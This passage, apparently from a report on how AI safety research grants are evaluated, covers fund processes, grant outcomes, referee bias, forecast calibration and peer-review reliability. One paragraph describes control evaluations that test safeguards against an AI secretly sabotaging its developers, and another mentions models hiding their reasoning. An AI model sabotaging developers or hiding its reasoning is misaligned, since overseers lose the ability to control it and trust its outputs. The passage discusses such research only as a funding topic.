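Three other grants went to independent theoretical researchers. Another manager gave nearly the same reasons for each, saying that the research directions were promising and that the manager had learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the applicant. Researchers at MIRI would assess the work later. One applicant had spent a summer at a complex systems institute and six months as co-founder of a hardware start-up. Another had led six engineers at a software company that the applicant and the manager had founded together. Anyone can confirm jobs like these,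 but they are weak evidence that someone can do original theory. The rest of the case depended on private conversations. A long technical conversation is a real test, but it also favours the quick and polished talkers Goldman warned about.

The smallest grant of the round paid someone to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. The manager had heard generally good things about the applicant but hadn't had time to look into them, and was less confident about this grant than about any other they recommended.

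When managers turned down a plausible application, it was usually because they didn't think the project would be valuable enough even if it went well. The second most common reason was doubt that the applicant could carry it out. Some applicants wanted to answer a question that didn't seem important, and some applicants' earlier research on similar topics didn't seem very good. Others proposed a project that would be worthwhile only if done exceptionally well, but had no track record in the area and no referee whom the manager trusted to be calibrated.

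The fund didn't expect applicants from other technical fields to have done alignment research already. For a physicist, for example, a manager would ask whether their work was impressive by the standards of physics, look at credentials and references, and give a lot of weight to whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic. The bar was lower for these applicants because funding a capable person to try alignment research might lead to a whole career of good work. If one in ten such grantees became a strong researcher, grants of $35,000 would add up to $350,000 per strong researcher. That could be excellent value, provided someone identified the strong researcher among the ten.

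In 2023 the fund illustrated its priorities by ranking invented but representative applications. A highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science who wanted to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ranked near the top. A computer scientist who wanted to move into agent foundations ranked much lower, because the fund had already paid for retraining in machine learning safety without substantial results. A student who needed $2,000 to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference ranked lower still. The managers didn't think the research was particularly impactful, and they gave little weight to the conference's acceptance of the paper.

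In a typical borderline application, a fairly prominent mentor was excited about the project, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers were not. Such applications usually scored a little above 2. The fund raised its funding threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023, as donations fell and applications rose. The same proposal could therefore succeed one year and fail the next, and another funder would be wrong to treat the rejection as a judgment of the research.

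### From 34 grants to 263

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and approved 34, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and approved 263, worth about $9.1 million. Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund between three and ten hours a week. At that volume, even ten managers working six hours a week would have had only about three and a half hours per application, including time for correspondence and references.

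By 2023 most applications no longer got a second opinion, and only one manager looked at them, with the chair as a check. In the earlier example of reviewers with a reliability and validity of 0.2, dropping from three scores to one lowers validity from 0.29 to 0.2. The departing chair thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". The fund had also become slow, with a median response time of 29 days and some very long waits. It struggled to hire managers for technical alignment because qualified people preferred to do their own research.

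The approval rate nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. If the applicants were equally good and the managers equally accurate in both years, the advantage of a typical funded project over a typical application would have shrunk by about a quarter (selection intensity falls from 1.52 to 1.16). The fund thought applications had improved, which may have offset this, but there is no independent evidence either way.

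The fund also stopped requiring detailed public reports on its grants and allowed some grantees to stay out of its public database. The chair thought making more good grants mattered more than informing outsiders. That may well have been right for the applicants at the time, but it left outsiders with less information to check.

### What became of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out. Sempere searched Google and two forums where people in the field post their work, and judged each grant by whether it had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable. The evaluation was deliberately quick, and Sempere consulted few other people. It excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

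| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six grants with very little information, which also received more than a third of the money:

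| Assumption about the six unknowns | As expected or better | Better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| None succeeded | 11 of 23 (48%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% without showing a calculation. If success means doing at least as well as expected, that range is too low for these 23 grants, whatever the unknown results were. The range fits if success means doing better than expected, as 35% of the grants with known results did. It also fits the first definition if one adds the five omitted grants to the total and counts every grant without a known result as a failure, which gives 11 of 28, or 39%.

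Counting the unknowns as failures is probably too harsh. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online and found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Leaving the unknowns out gives 65%, but with only 17 grants the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%.

Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which is some evidence that expectations were about right but doesn't show how much good the grants did. In a fund that hopes for rare hits, one grant could be worth more than the other 22 combined, and Sempere's categories would not show it. Sempere found the rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. A reader's first reaction was the opposite, that a fund looking for hits should fail more often. Choosing between these views would require estimating how valuable the successes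 were.

Sempere published two of the assessments as examples. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant better than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000 and was still running events about two years later, according to its organiser, so Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected. Neither grant paid for alignment research, nor did many others in the sample.

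The most useful finding for a reviewer is that grantees who had already done work similar to what they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Another reader of the full set of assessments had a similar impression, and distinguished people who had already produced something valuable from people who merely seemed prestigious. For an applicant with few publications, this suggests looking for a small piece of similar work, such as a careful blog post or a replication of someone else's experiment, rather than famous employers.

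Sempere gave no figures for this finding, and the sample is too small to provide strong evidence. If, for example, eight of nine experienced grantees and three of eight inexperienced ones succeeded, a gap at least that large in favour of experience would arise by chance alone about 4% of the time. If one experienced grantee's verdict changed from success to failure, that figure would rise to 12%. One person made all the verdicts, and at least some of them were close calls.

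The method is also probably biased in favour of experienced people. Those who have done similar work before tend to have a blog, a code repository or a reputation, so a web search is more likely to find their later work. This may explain part of the apparent benefit of experience. Sempere suspected a related bias in judging research grants. The ones that went badly seemed to have had less well-defined plans, but knowing the outcome might have influenced that impression.

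Even if the finding is right, a funder who follows it strictly will support only people who could afford to do their first project unpaid. Small trial grants are one way to avoid this. The fund mostly looked at how a grant had gone when the same person applied again, so it learned little about people who gave up or found money elsewhere.

### Non-specialists judge the judges

Donors who couldn't assess the fund's grants could ask someone else to assess the fund. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assessed the Long-Term Future Fund and a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended both, and Giving What We Can split the budget of a new fund of its own equally between them. It concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money,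 but needed to record its reasoning better and respond to applicants faster.

The evaluators spent about ten working days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence. They acknowledged having little direct expertise, limited help from outside experts and incomplete access to information. Giving What We Can and both funds belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

The companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), describes how such evaluators checked a technical grant. The reasoning seemed logical and they found no gaps in it, but they had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. They were better able to assess an older grant to an organisation they knew, because Longview had written down forecasts for it. They looked up the results and found that the organisation had met or exceeded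 the forecasts. This check required specific predictions made beforehand, but no technical expertise.

Townsend thought that Longview's process had less room for improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but did not think this implied that Longview made better grants. A donor can use this kind of review to rule out a careless fund, but not to show that a careful one picks good research.

The recommendation also meant less than some donors assumed. Giving What We Can was looking for the best available option in each area, and knew of no clearly better one for reducing catastrophic risks. One donor had seen the fund listed beside GiveWell, which recommends global health charities based on detailed cost-effectiveness analyses, and complained of having assumed that the two were equally well tested.

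The donor relies on Giving What We Can, which relies on the fund, whose managers rely on researchers they trust. If those researchers are wrong about a project, neither the managers nor anyone relying on them is likely to notice.

### What a reference is worth

Large science funders have better data than the Long-Term Future Fund on what happens when applicants choose their own referees. The Australian Research Council used to let applicants nominate some of their assessors. Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond studied 2,330 proposals that each had at least one assessor nominated by the applicant and one chosen by the council's panel. The assessors nominated by applicants gave substantially higher ratings in all nine groups of disciplines. Their ratings also agreed less with those of other assessors and with the council's final assessment.

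Perhaps applicants nominate generous people, or people who understand their work better. The study could test the first explanation because some assessors had been nominated by one applicant and chosen by the panel for another proposal. They gave inflated ratings only when an applicant had nominated them. The second explanation is harder to rule out entirely, because the study compared ratings with other people's opinions and not with how the research turned out. *Improving the peer review process for grant applications* (2008), which summarises the research programme, reports that the inflated ratings from applicants' nominees were the only major systematic bias the researchers found. They had also checked for effects of age, gender, university and academic rank. The council stopped using nominated assessors.

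Switzerland's national science foundation had a similar experience and also stopped using reviewers suggested by applicants. Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, analysed 38,250 reviews of 12,294 applications to the foundation. Applicant-suggested reviewers gave scores 0.49 points higher on a six-point scale, after adjustment for field, the applicant's age and other factors. That is about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to lift an average review to roughly the 65th percentile. The foundation had already checked whether reviewers had published with the applicant in the previous five years or worked at the same institution, so screening out close colleagues evidently didn't solve the problem.

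References from mentors are a different kind of evidence, because a mentor knows the person. The closest data come from university admissions. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters correlated positively but weakly with later performance. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that most of the individual analyses drew on only five or six studies, and that letters generally added little to grades and test scores. Letters did slightly improve predictions of whether graduate students would finish their degrees. Finishing depends a great deal on motivation, so this result is relevant to a fund paying someone to work alone for a year.

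Two later studies are more encouraging about letters. Hall et al. (2017) looked at biomedical doctoral students who started at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. The ratings that came with their recommendation letters correlated with how much they later published, while grades, test scores, interviews and the amount of earlier research experience did not. However, the university had already selected these students, probably using some of the same information, and studying only similar, already selected people weakens measured correlations, a problem called range restriction. Grades might predict a lot across all applicants even if they predict almost nothing among those admitted. The same could be true of research experience, so that result may not conflict with Sempere's.

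*Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,320 applications to a leading economics doctoral programme and found that some referees were much more useful than others. Referees who wrote for several applicants were less inclined to give everyone top marks, and their ratings were more informative. They were few, and on average they were more distinguished economists. A mentor who has supervised thirty newcomers to alignment and will say which three were best is similarly valuable, and probably just as scarce.

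Applicants choose their referees, so praise is common and carries little information. If referees praise 95% of good applicants and 85% of weak ones, praise multiplies the odds that an applicant is good by only 1.12. A lukewarm reference, which 5% of good applicants and 15% of weak ones receive, divides those odds by three. A reviewer therefore learns more by asking questions that make it easy for a referee to be lukewarm, such as how the applicant compares with others the referee has supervised.

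In alignment, the Swiss rules on conflicts of interest might exclude most of the people who understand a given proposal. The fund's managers were part of the same small community. They worked mainly on research, policy or running organisations, and often knew applicants and referees personally. Knowing them helped managers learn which referees praised everyone and hear criticism that nobody would put in a letter. But an unknown applicant whose only referee was also unknown could be turned down partly because the manager had no way to interpret the praise. One former manager became sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

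A funder can learn more from referees by choosing some of them itself and asking the same ones about several applicants. A trial at the Australian council suggests that this kind of comparison helps. *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2006) reports that ordinary review had a reliability of 0.475 for ratings of the project and 0.572 for ratings of the researcher. When readers who each saw many proposals did the scoring in psychology and education, the figures rose to 0.643 and 0.881. Under both systems, people agreed more about the researcher than about the project. This is encouraging for a fund that chooses grants mainly by judging the applicant, unless the readers agreed because they all knew the researcher's reputation.

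### Closing the fund

In 2026 the managers decided to close the Long-Term Future Fund. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explained that other funders now made many grants of the same kind, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of their favourite grants had also been legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, didn't want to hand the name to a new team because its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go to existing applicants and other projects, partly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. A reader pointed out that many recipients would probably be friends and former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

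Giving What We Can accepted Parikh's reasoning about the track record. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) it declined to carry its recommendation over to the new fund, which it plans to evaluate in early 2027. It had hoped to assess several funders in this area during 2026, but only one of the eight it approached was available and ready.

The two funds also differ on who should judge proposals. Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers could understand the field deeply enough, and preferred to rely on people who spent most of their time working in it. EA Funds has given the new fund a full-time team, led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation. It plans to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, with assessments of impact and representative examples of what it funded and why. If the examples include what the fund expects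 each project to achieve, anyone who repeats Sempere's exercise in a few years can compare the results with predictions made at the time.

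## The UK Alignment Project and the written theory of change, 2025–2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. It invited researchers from any country and discipline, including people who had never thought about alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers often knew an applicant, or knew someone who did, but the Institute could rarely count on such connections, so it had to rely much more on written applications.

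The fund started with just over £15 million from the institute and partners such as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

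### How 800 applications became 60 grants

All applicants first filled in a short form. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed the team's five most relevant past outputs and linked to an online profile. The guidance suggested using the problem section to explain what the problem was, why it mattered, how the team would solve it and what was new, which left 125 words for the method if an applicant divided the space evenly.

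The institute published five criteria for judging these forms:

- **Relevance:** the project addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's aims.
- **Feasibility:** the objectives and methods are clear, and the plan is realistic for the time and money available.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
- **Actionability:** the project will produce tangible outputs, and the applicant explains how they will reach people who can use them.
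- **Capacity:** the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, at a reasonable cost.

The theory of change mostly comes under relevance and actionability. Feasibility and innovation concern the method, and both are hard to judge from 125 words. Reviewers probably relied heavily on the five past outputs.

Roughly seven in eight applications were rejected at the short form, which accounted for some 700 of about 740 rejections. Of the shortlisted applications, 59% won a grant. Selection intensity, as defined earlier, was about 1.6 at the short form and 0.65 at the full application. Even if judgements of the short form had a validity of only 0.2 and judgements of the full application had twice that, the short form would have raised the quality of the funded projects more (by 0.33 standard deviations, against 0.26 at most).

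The institute planned to do this sorting in the week between the 10 September deadline and the 17 September results. At half an hour per form, reading each one once would take 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten people. A funder with a similar process might do better to shift some effort from later stages to this one, for example by reading every form near the cut-off twice.

### The research sponsors

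Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks working with a research sponsor, an expert the institute assigned to the proposal. Sponsors advised on scope, method, risks and budget, and the institute's team helped applicants sharpen their theory of change. A separate panel assessed the finished applications. The institute kept sponsors off this panel "to avoid advocacy bias" (UK AI Security Institute, *Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

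The separation was sensible, but it covered only the later and smaller part of the selection. Sponsors had also reviewed the short forms, so the independent panel saw only proposals that had passed the sponsors' review, in versions the sponsors had helped improve.

Outsiders may also wonder about the fund's grant to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, because the UK AI Security Institute lists Bengio among the expert advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus. That doesn't show that Bengio had any part in the decision, and the institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the short form onwards. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists alive, so a fund that excluded every adviser's organisation would lose some strong applicants. It would still help donors to know who stepped aside from which decisions.

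The coaching could easily have improved both the research and the documents. Take the team that wants to repeat the planted-flaw experiment. A sponsor might point out that the team needs a comparison model without the flaw, which would improve the experiment. Or the sponsor might suggest a paragraph on how AI companies would use the results, which would improve only the application. A panel that reads only the final version can't tell which kind of help the applicant received. Giving the panel the original short form and a list of changes would mostly solve this.

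A better document has some value of its own. The fund gave a grant to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour and are applying those tools to AI systems. Specialists in alignment might easily misread a proposal in the vocabulary of another field, and a sponsor can translate. The cost is that a coached theory of change says less about the applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund gave newcomers a lot of credit for showing that they understood the topic, but after three weeks with a sponsor, some of the understanding on the page may be the sponsor's. (AI models, which can now write a fluent theory of change for almost anything, create the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

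### When the funder supplies the reasons

Open Philanthropy took a different approach in early 2025. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in the 21 research areas mentioned earlier, and explained why the funder thought each one mattered. Applicants started by submitting just 300 words. Open Philanthropy had already made the case for studying, say, whether models can hide their reasoning, so applicants mainly had to show that their project fitted an area and that they could carry it out. The funder might later ask them to connect the project to its reasons for supporting that area. For small grants, a fuller plan and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision.

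Specific requirements for proposals make a non-specialist's job easier. For example, Open Philanthropy sought proposals for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system were secretly trying to sabotage its developers. It required these proposals to include realistic tasks in which a malicious model could do harm, a team to design the safeguards, and an opposing team to try to get past them. Any careful reader can check whether a proposal has all three, but not whether the opposing team is any good.

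The disadvantage is that if Open Philanthropy's reasoning about an area was wrong, it was wrong for every grant in that area, whereas sixty applicants with their own theories of change will make at least some different mistakes. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked eight areas as favourites and set a higher bar for three, including conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A proposal like MIRI's early agenda would probably have faced the higher bar.

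The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave two broad goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that don't attempt them. It then listed questions for each discipline. Applicants to the UK fund could also propose other research.

A 2026 proposal would take the division of labour further by having funders judge project ideas and project leaders separately. Applicants usually have to identify a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and volunteer to run it, and grantmakers must assess all of that together. Under the proposal, people with a broad view of the field would write and assess the ideas, and funders would then look for someone to lead each one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something similar. It pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, accepts proposals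 from people who don't want to run the project, and helps to find a leader.

This would stop a good idea from failing because the wrong person had it. It suits work that one person can specify and another can carry out, such as building a test suite, but it suits theoretical research much less well, because the plan changes every few weeks and depends on the researcher's judgement. A researcher's choice of problem is also some of the best evidence of that judgement, and a funder who assigns the problems loses that evidence.

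### One funded project as a chain of steps

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford received a grant to make AI training more predictable. During training, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Many settings of the weights can do well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If it works as intended, researchers could predict what kind of solution training will produce, and perhaps influence it.

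The institute's short description implies a chain of at least six links, which the full application presumably argued in more detail:

| Link | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| Today's optimisers give results that are hard to predict | Mostly, by asking specialists with no stake in the project |
| The new optimiser follows a known distribution | No, but a mathematician or physicist can check the derivation |
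| It works well on models of a meaningful size | Yes, after the experiments, by comparing its speed and performance with a standard optimiser's |
| Researchers can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions | Only partly, by asking how the team will recognise an aligned solution |
| The steering still works on far more capable models | No, and neither can anyone else yet |
| AI companies adopt it | Partly, by asking developers what would persuade them to switch |

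Writing out the chain shows where to ask questions. The description contrasts "more complex, aligned solutions" with "simpler, misaligned ones". A reviewer without mathematical training can ask why the aligned solution should be more complex, and what the team will do if it isn't. A vague answer would be a bad sign, although a confident one might still be wrong.

Confirming the testable links would still leave the whole chain in doubt. If each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 26% chance. Confirming that today's optimisers are unpredictable and that the new one works on larger models would raise that to 41%. But if the chance of steering training towards aligned solutions is really 20%, the whole chain has only about a 10% chance, even with the other two links confirmed. Adding a link makes a theory of change look more thorough,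 but it can only lower the probability that all of it is true.

Multiplying like this can undervalue a proposal, because research often proves useful in ways nobody planned. It can also leave out harm. A faster optimiser would help companies build more capable AI whether or not anyone learned to steer it, so success at the third link is of uncertain value without success at the fourth.

### How often plausible stories come true

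The best evidence on this comes from behavioural science, where researchers can test many plausible ideas at once. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a trial of 53 programmes meant to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, working in separate teams, designed the programmes, which used text messages, emails and small rewards. Each had a plausible rationale. For example, some told members how much other Americans exercised, because people tend to copy one another.

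The programmes ran for four weeks. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, notes that 24 of the 53 had a statistically significant effect, raising visits by 9% to 27% above the control group's average of 1.48 a week. Two programmes told members that exercise was common, and one finished third while the other finished last. The one that finished third also said that exercise was becoming more common, which might explain the gap, but a programme that described exercise as uncommon but rising had little effect.

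Milkman's team had also asked outsiders to predict the effects. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed the forecasts of 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies. They expected the average programme to add 2.5 gym visits a week, which would have taken members from about one and a half visits a week to four. It actually added about one visit every six weeks, so their forecast was 15 times the actual effect. The practitioners overestimated all 53 programmes, and predicting no effect from any of them would have been far more accurate.

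Experience seems to improve forecasts only a little. Bowen also looked at how well 237 behavioural scientists predicted the results of trials by two large American "nudge units", which test small changes to how public services communicate. The scientists expected the average trial to increase the desired behaviour by 5 percentage points, but the actual increase was 1.6. Those who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the increase by 2.2 points.

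However, a funder choosing among proposals needs to know which will do best more than how well each will do. Milkman and colleagues concluded that forecasters couldn't predict the ranking either. Collins thinks this conclusion was premature, because each forecaster saw only three programmes, and each programme got only five forecasts from practitioners, nine from public health academics and 17 from lay people. The programmes' measured effects were also too close together for the trial to distinguish most of them.

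A later trial of 22 text messages encouraging vaccination was a fairer test of forecasters, because they saw all the messages. Lay people's predictions correlated with the results at 0.6, but those of the scientists who had designed the messages showed no detectable correlation. Neither group picked out the most successful message.

The comparison is encouraging for non-specialists, but it probably doesn't apply to the technical parts of alignment, because most people know from experience how text messages get ignored and few have comparable experience of neural networks. The tendency to overestimate is more likely to apply, since experts expected far too much even from a gym programme, which has a short causal chain and many earlier studies behind it. A reviewer should start from how often similar projects have worked and let a good theory of change move that estimate only modestly.

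### Open Philanthropy's record of its own predictions

Grantmakers can find out how good their own forecasts are if they write them down. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach predictions to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the record across all the foundation's causes. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, and had marked 743 of them true or false. Grouping Prieto's figures into wider bands gives:

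| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

Staff were well calibrated, meaning things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The exception was predictions above 90%, of which only five of eight came true.

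Open Philanthropy's staff were much worse at telling successes from failures in advance. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always saying 50% scores 0.25, perfect foresight scores 0, and the staff scored 0.217. Prieto's breakdown of the score implies that their forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcomes, or a correlation of nearly 0.4.

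That is respectable by the standards of grant review, especially since staff spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. But many predictions concerned events such as hiring staff, publishing something or earning a renewal, and the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. Staff had also not yet scored 487 predictions that were already due. One of Prieto's examples gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. That outcome would confirm the expert's endorsement without showing whether the work had reduced any risk.

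These forecasts test the early steps of a theory of change, which concern what a team will produce. A funder can reasonably trust its staff's judgement more on those steps than on the later ones, where nobody has a track record.

### The argument over scoring rubrics

Critics of AI safety funders, thinking mainly of policy grants, have urged them to adopt the written scoring rubrics common in other areas of philanthropy. For instance, rubrics for American programmes that rehouse homeless people have given up to eight points for providing as many flats as promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for raising their incomes.

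A rubric makes reviewers decide beforehand what they care about, and lets other people criticise the choice. Applicants also learn what the funder wants. A reviewer who likes a project that doesn't meet the criteria has to misdescribe it to give it a high score, which most people are reluctant to do. Supporters of rubrics don't want the total score to be binding, so a reviewer who thinks it is misleading could overrule it and explain why in writing.

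The usual reply is that rubrics reward what is easy to state. Progress towards aligned superintelligence can't be counted the way flats can, so a rubric for alignment has to ask about things like clear objectives and tangible outputs. An applicant with a routine project can easily satisfy those requirements, but someone with a strange and possibly important idea may not know what the output will be. MIRI's *Logical Induction* would have scored poorly on actionability because its algorithm is too slow to be practical.

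The UK fund's rule made this worse in principle, because an application had to pass all five criteria. Suppose reviewers misjudge each criterion 10% of the time, and these errors are independent. A good proposal then passes all five only 59% of the time. The rule is much better at keeping out weak proposals, since one that should fail a single criterion gets through less than 7% of the time. A funder with far more good applications than money can accept those losses. But if most of the value lies in a few exceptional projects, rejecting 41% of them is a serious loss. In practice the institute may have been more flexible, as it also told applicants that it assessed the short forms "holistically".

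The criticism is stronger against using a rubric to make the decision than against using one to record it. Scoring the problem, the method and the team separately, rather than giving one overall score, would let a funder check years later which scores, if any, had predicted how projects turned out. To protect unusual proposals, the funder could let each reviewer rescue one application per round whose rubric scores are too low. Some funders instead draw lots among proposals that pass a quality check.

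### What has come out since

The institute has published the list of grantees and described what some of them plan to do. It pays them monthly in arrears as they report on milestones, and its staff will check each final report to see whether the project delivered the agreed outcomes. These checks cover the early links of the teams' theories of change. The fund recommended that projects last between six and 24 months, or four to six when the institute paid for them directly. A two-year project that started in March 2026 would finish in March 2028, so it is too early to judge the round as a whole.

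When the UK AI Security Institute announced the grants, it expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. By August, it said on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. It had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and apply again in a future round, but had not given them individual feedback.

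## Reviewers scoring the same US health research applications

Only one set of reviewers assessed each application to the Alignment Project, so nobody knows whether another set would have chosen the same 60. Medical research has better evidence on this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awards more than $20 billion a year through expert review. Researchers have several times asked different experts to score the same NIH applications, and the experts disagreed. They could follow the science, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

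### Four panels and 25 applications

At NIH, three reviewers read each application and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). A panel then discusses the better-scoring half and drops the rest. After each discussion, the three reviewers announce their final scores. The other panel members then score the application privately, and NIH expects them to stay within the announced range.

NIH keeps these meetings confidential, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set up its own. It recruited experienced reviewers and gave them 25 real cancer research applications with the names changed. NIH had funded 16 of these at the first attempt. The other nine were early versions that NIH had turned down, then funded after revision.

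Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, compared the ratings and written critiques of 43 individual reviewers and found no agreement in either. They estimated the reliability of a single rating at zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.14. Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reported that each reviewer was consistent in how they converted the number of weaknesses into a score, but that this conversion varied between reviewers. Two reviewers might find the same three weaknesses and give scores of 2 and 5. A funder who sees only the scores can't tell whether reviewers disagree about the research or about what the scores mean.

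The team had already published results from putting 42 reviewers into four panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical scores, disagreement usually means the average squared difference between two scores. Suppose this is 1 for two scores of the same application and 4 for two scores picked at random from all applications. Alpha is then 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Alpha is 1 if reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. By a common rule of thumb, scores are reliable if alpha is above 0.8 and support tentative conclusions if it is between 0.67 and 0.8.

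Before the meetings, alpha for individual reviewers was 0.08. Two people who had read the same application disagreed about 92% as much as two people who had read different ones. The meetings changed this within each panel but not between panels:

| Agreement (alpha) | Three reviewers, before discussion | Three reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
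| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The first panel gave one application, which the team called Abel, a final score of 20 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). This was the best score that panel gave. The second panel gave Abel a 29. The third panel gave Abel a 50, its worst score, and the fourth dropped the application without discussion.

Agreement within panels rose partly because the rules said most members were supposed to score inside a range that three colleagues had just announced. The apparent fall in agreement between panels is also misleading, because the 0.23 includes applications that panels later dropped. Among the applications they discussed, agreement between panels was already about zero (−0.01) beforehand. These figures suggest that discussion failed to bring the panels together, but they hardly support the claim in Hamilton's article that it amplified disagreement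 between groups. Pier and colleagues cite a similar result from a Finnish trial, whose organisers randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels to assess the same 65 applications and found that discussion did not improve reliability.

### How discussion can produce agreement without accuracy

The Wisconsin team filmed its meetings, and one exchange shows how easily reviewers can change their scores. Three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4 for an application. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems. One reviewer changed to a 5 and the other two immediately did the same, although nobody had said anything new about the research.

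The team counted 15 times that one panel member challenged another's score. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.98, but that figure is based on eight data points from four panels. The challenges may have caused the changes, or both may have been more common when the first scores were far apart.

People may follow a colleague because they think the colleague knows something, or because they want to get along with the group. The first reason is sometimes a good one. If one reviewer of the planted-flaw experiment notices that it has no comparison model, the others should lower their scores. A panel without that reviewer might miss the problem, and the two panels would then disagree because only one knew about it. So disagreement between panels doesn't show that both are wrong, and nobody knows what the right score for Abel was.

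But a panel's unanimity is very weak evidence that something like this happened. If three reviewers whose scores each have a reliability of 0.2 talk and all adopt their average score, they agree perfectly and the result has a reliability of 0.43, the same as averaging their scores by email. If they all adopt the most confident member's score instead, they also agree perfectly, but the reliability is still 0.2 because the other two scores no longer count.

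A funder that collects private scores before a discussion can also ask anyone who changes a score to write down the fact or argument that persuaded them.

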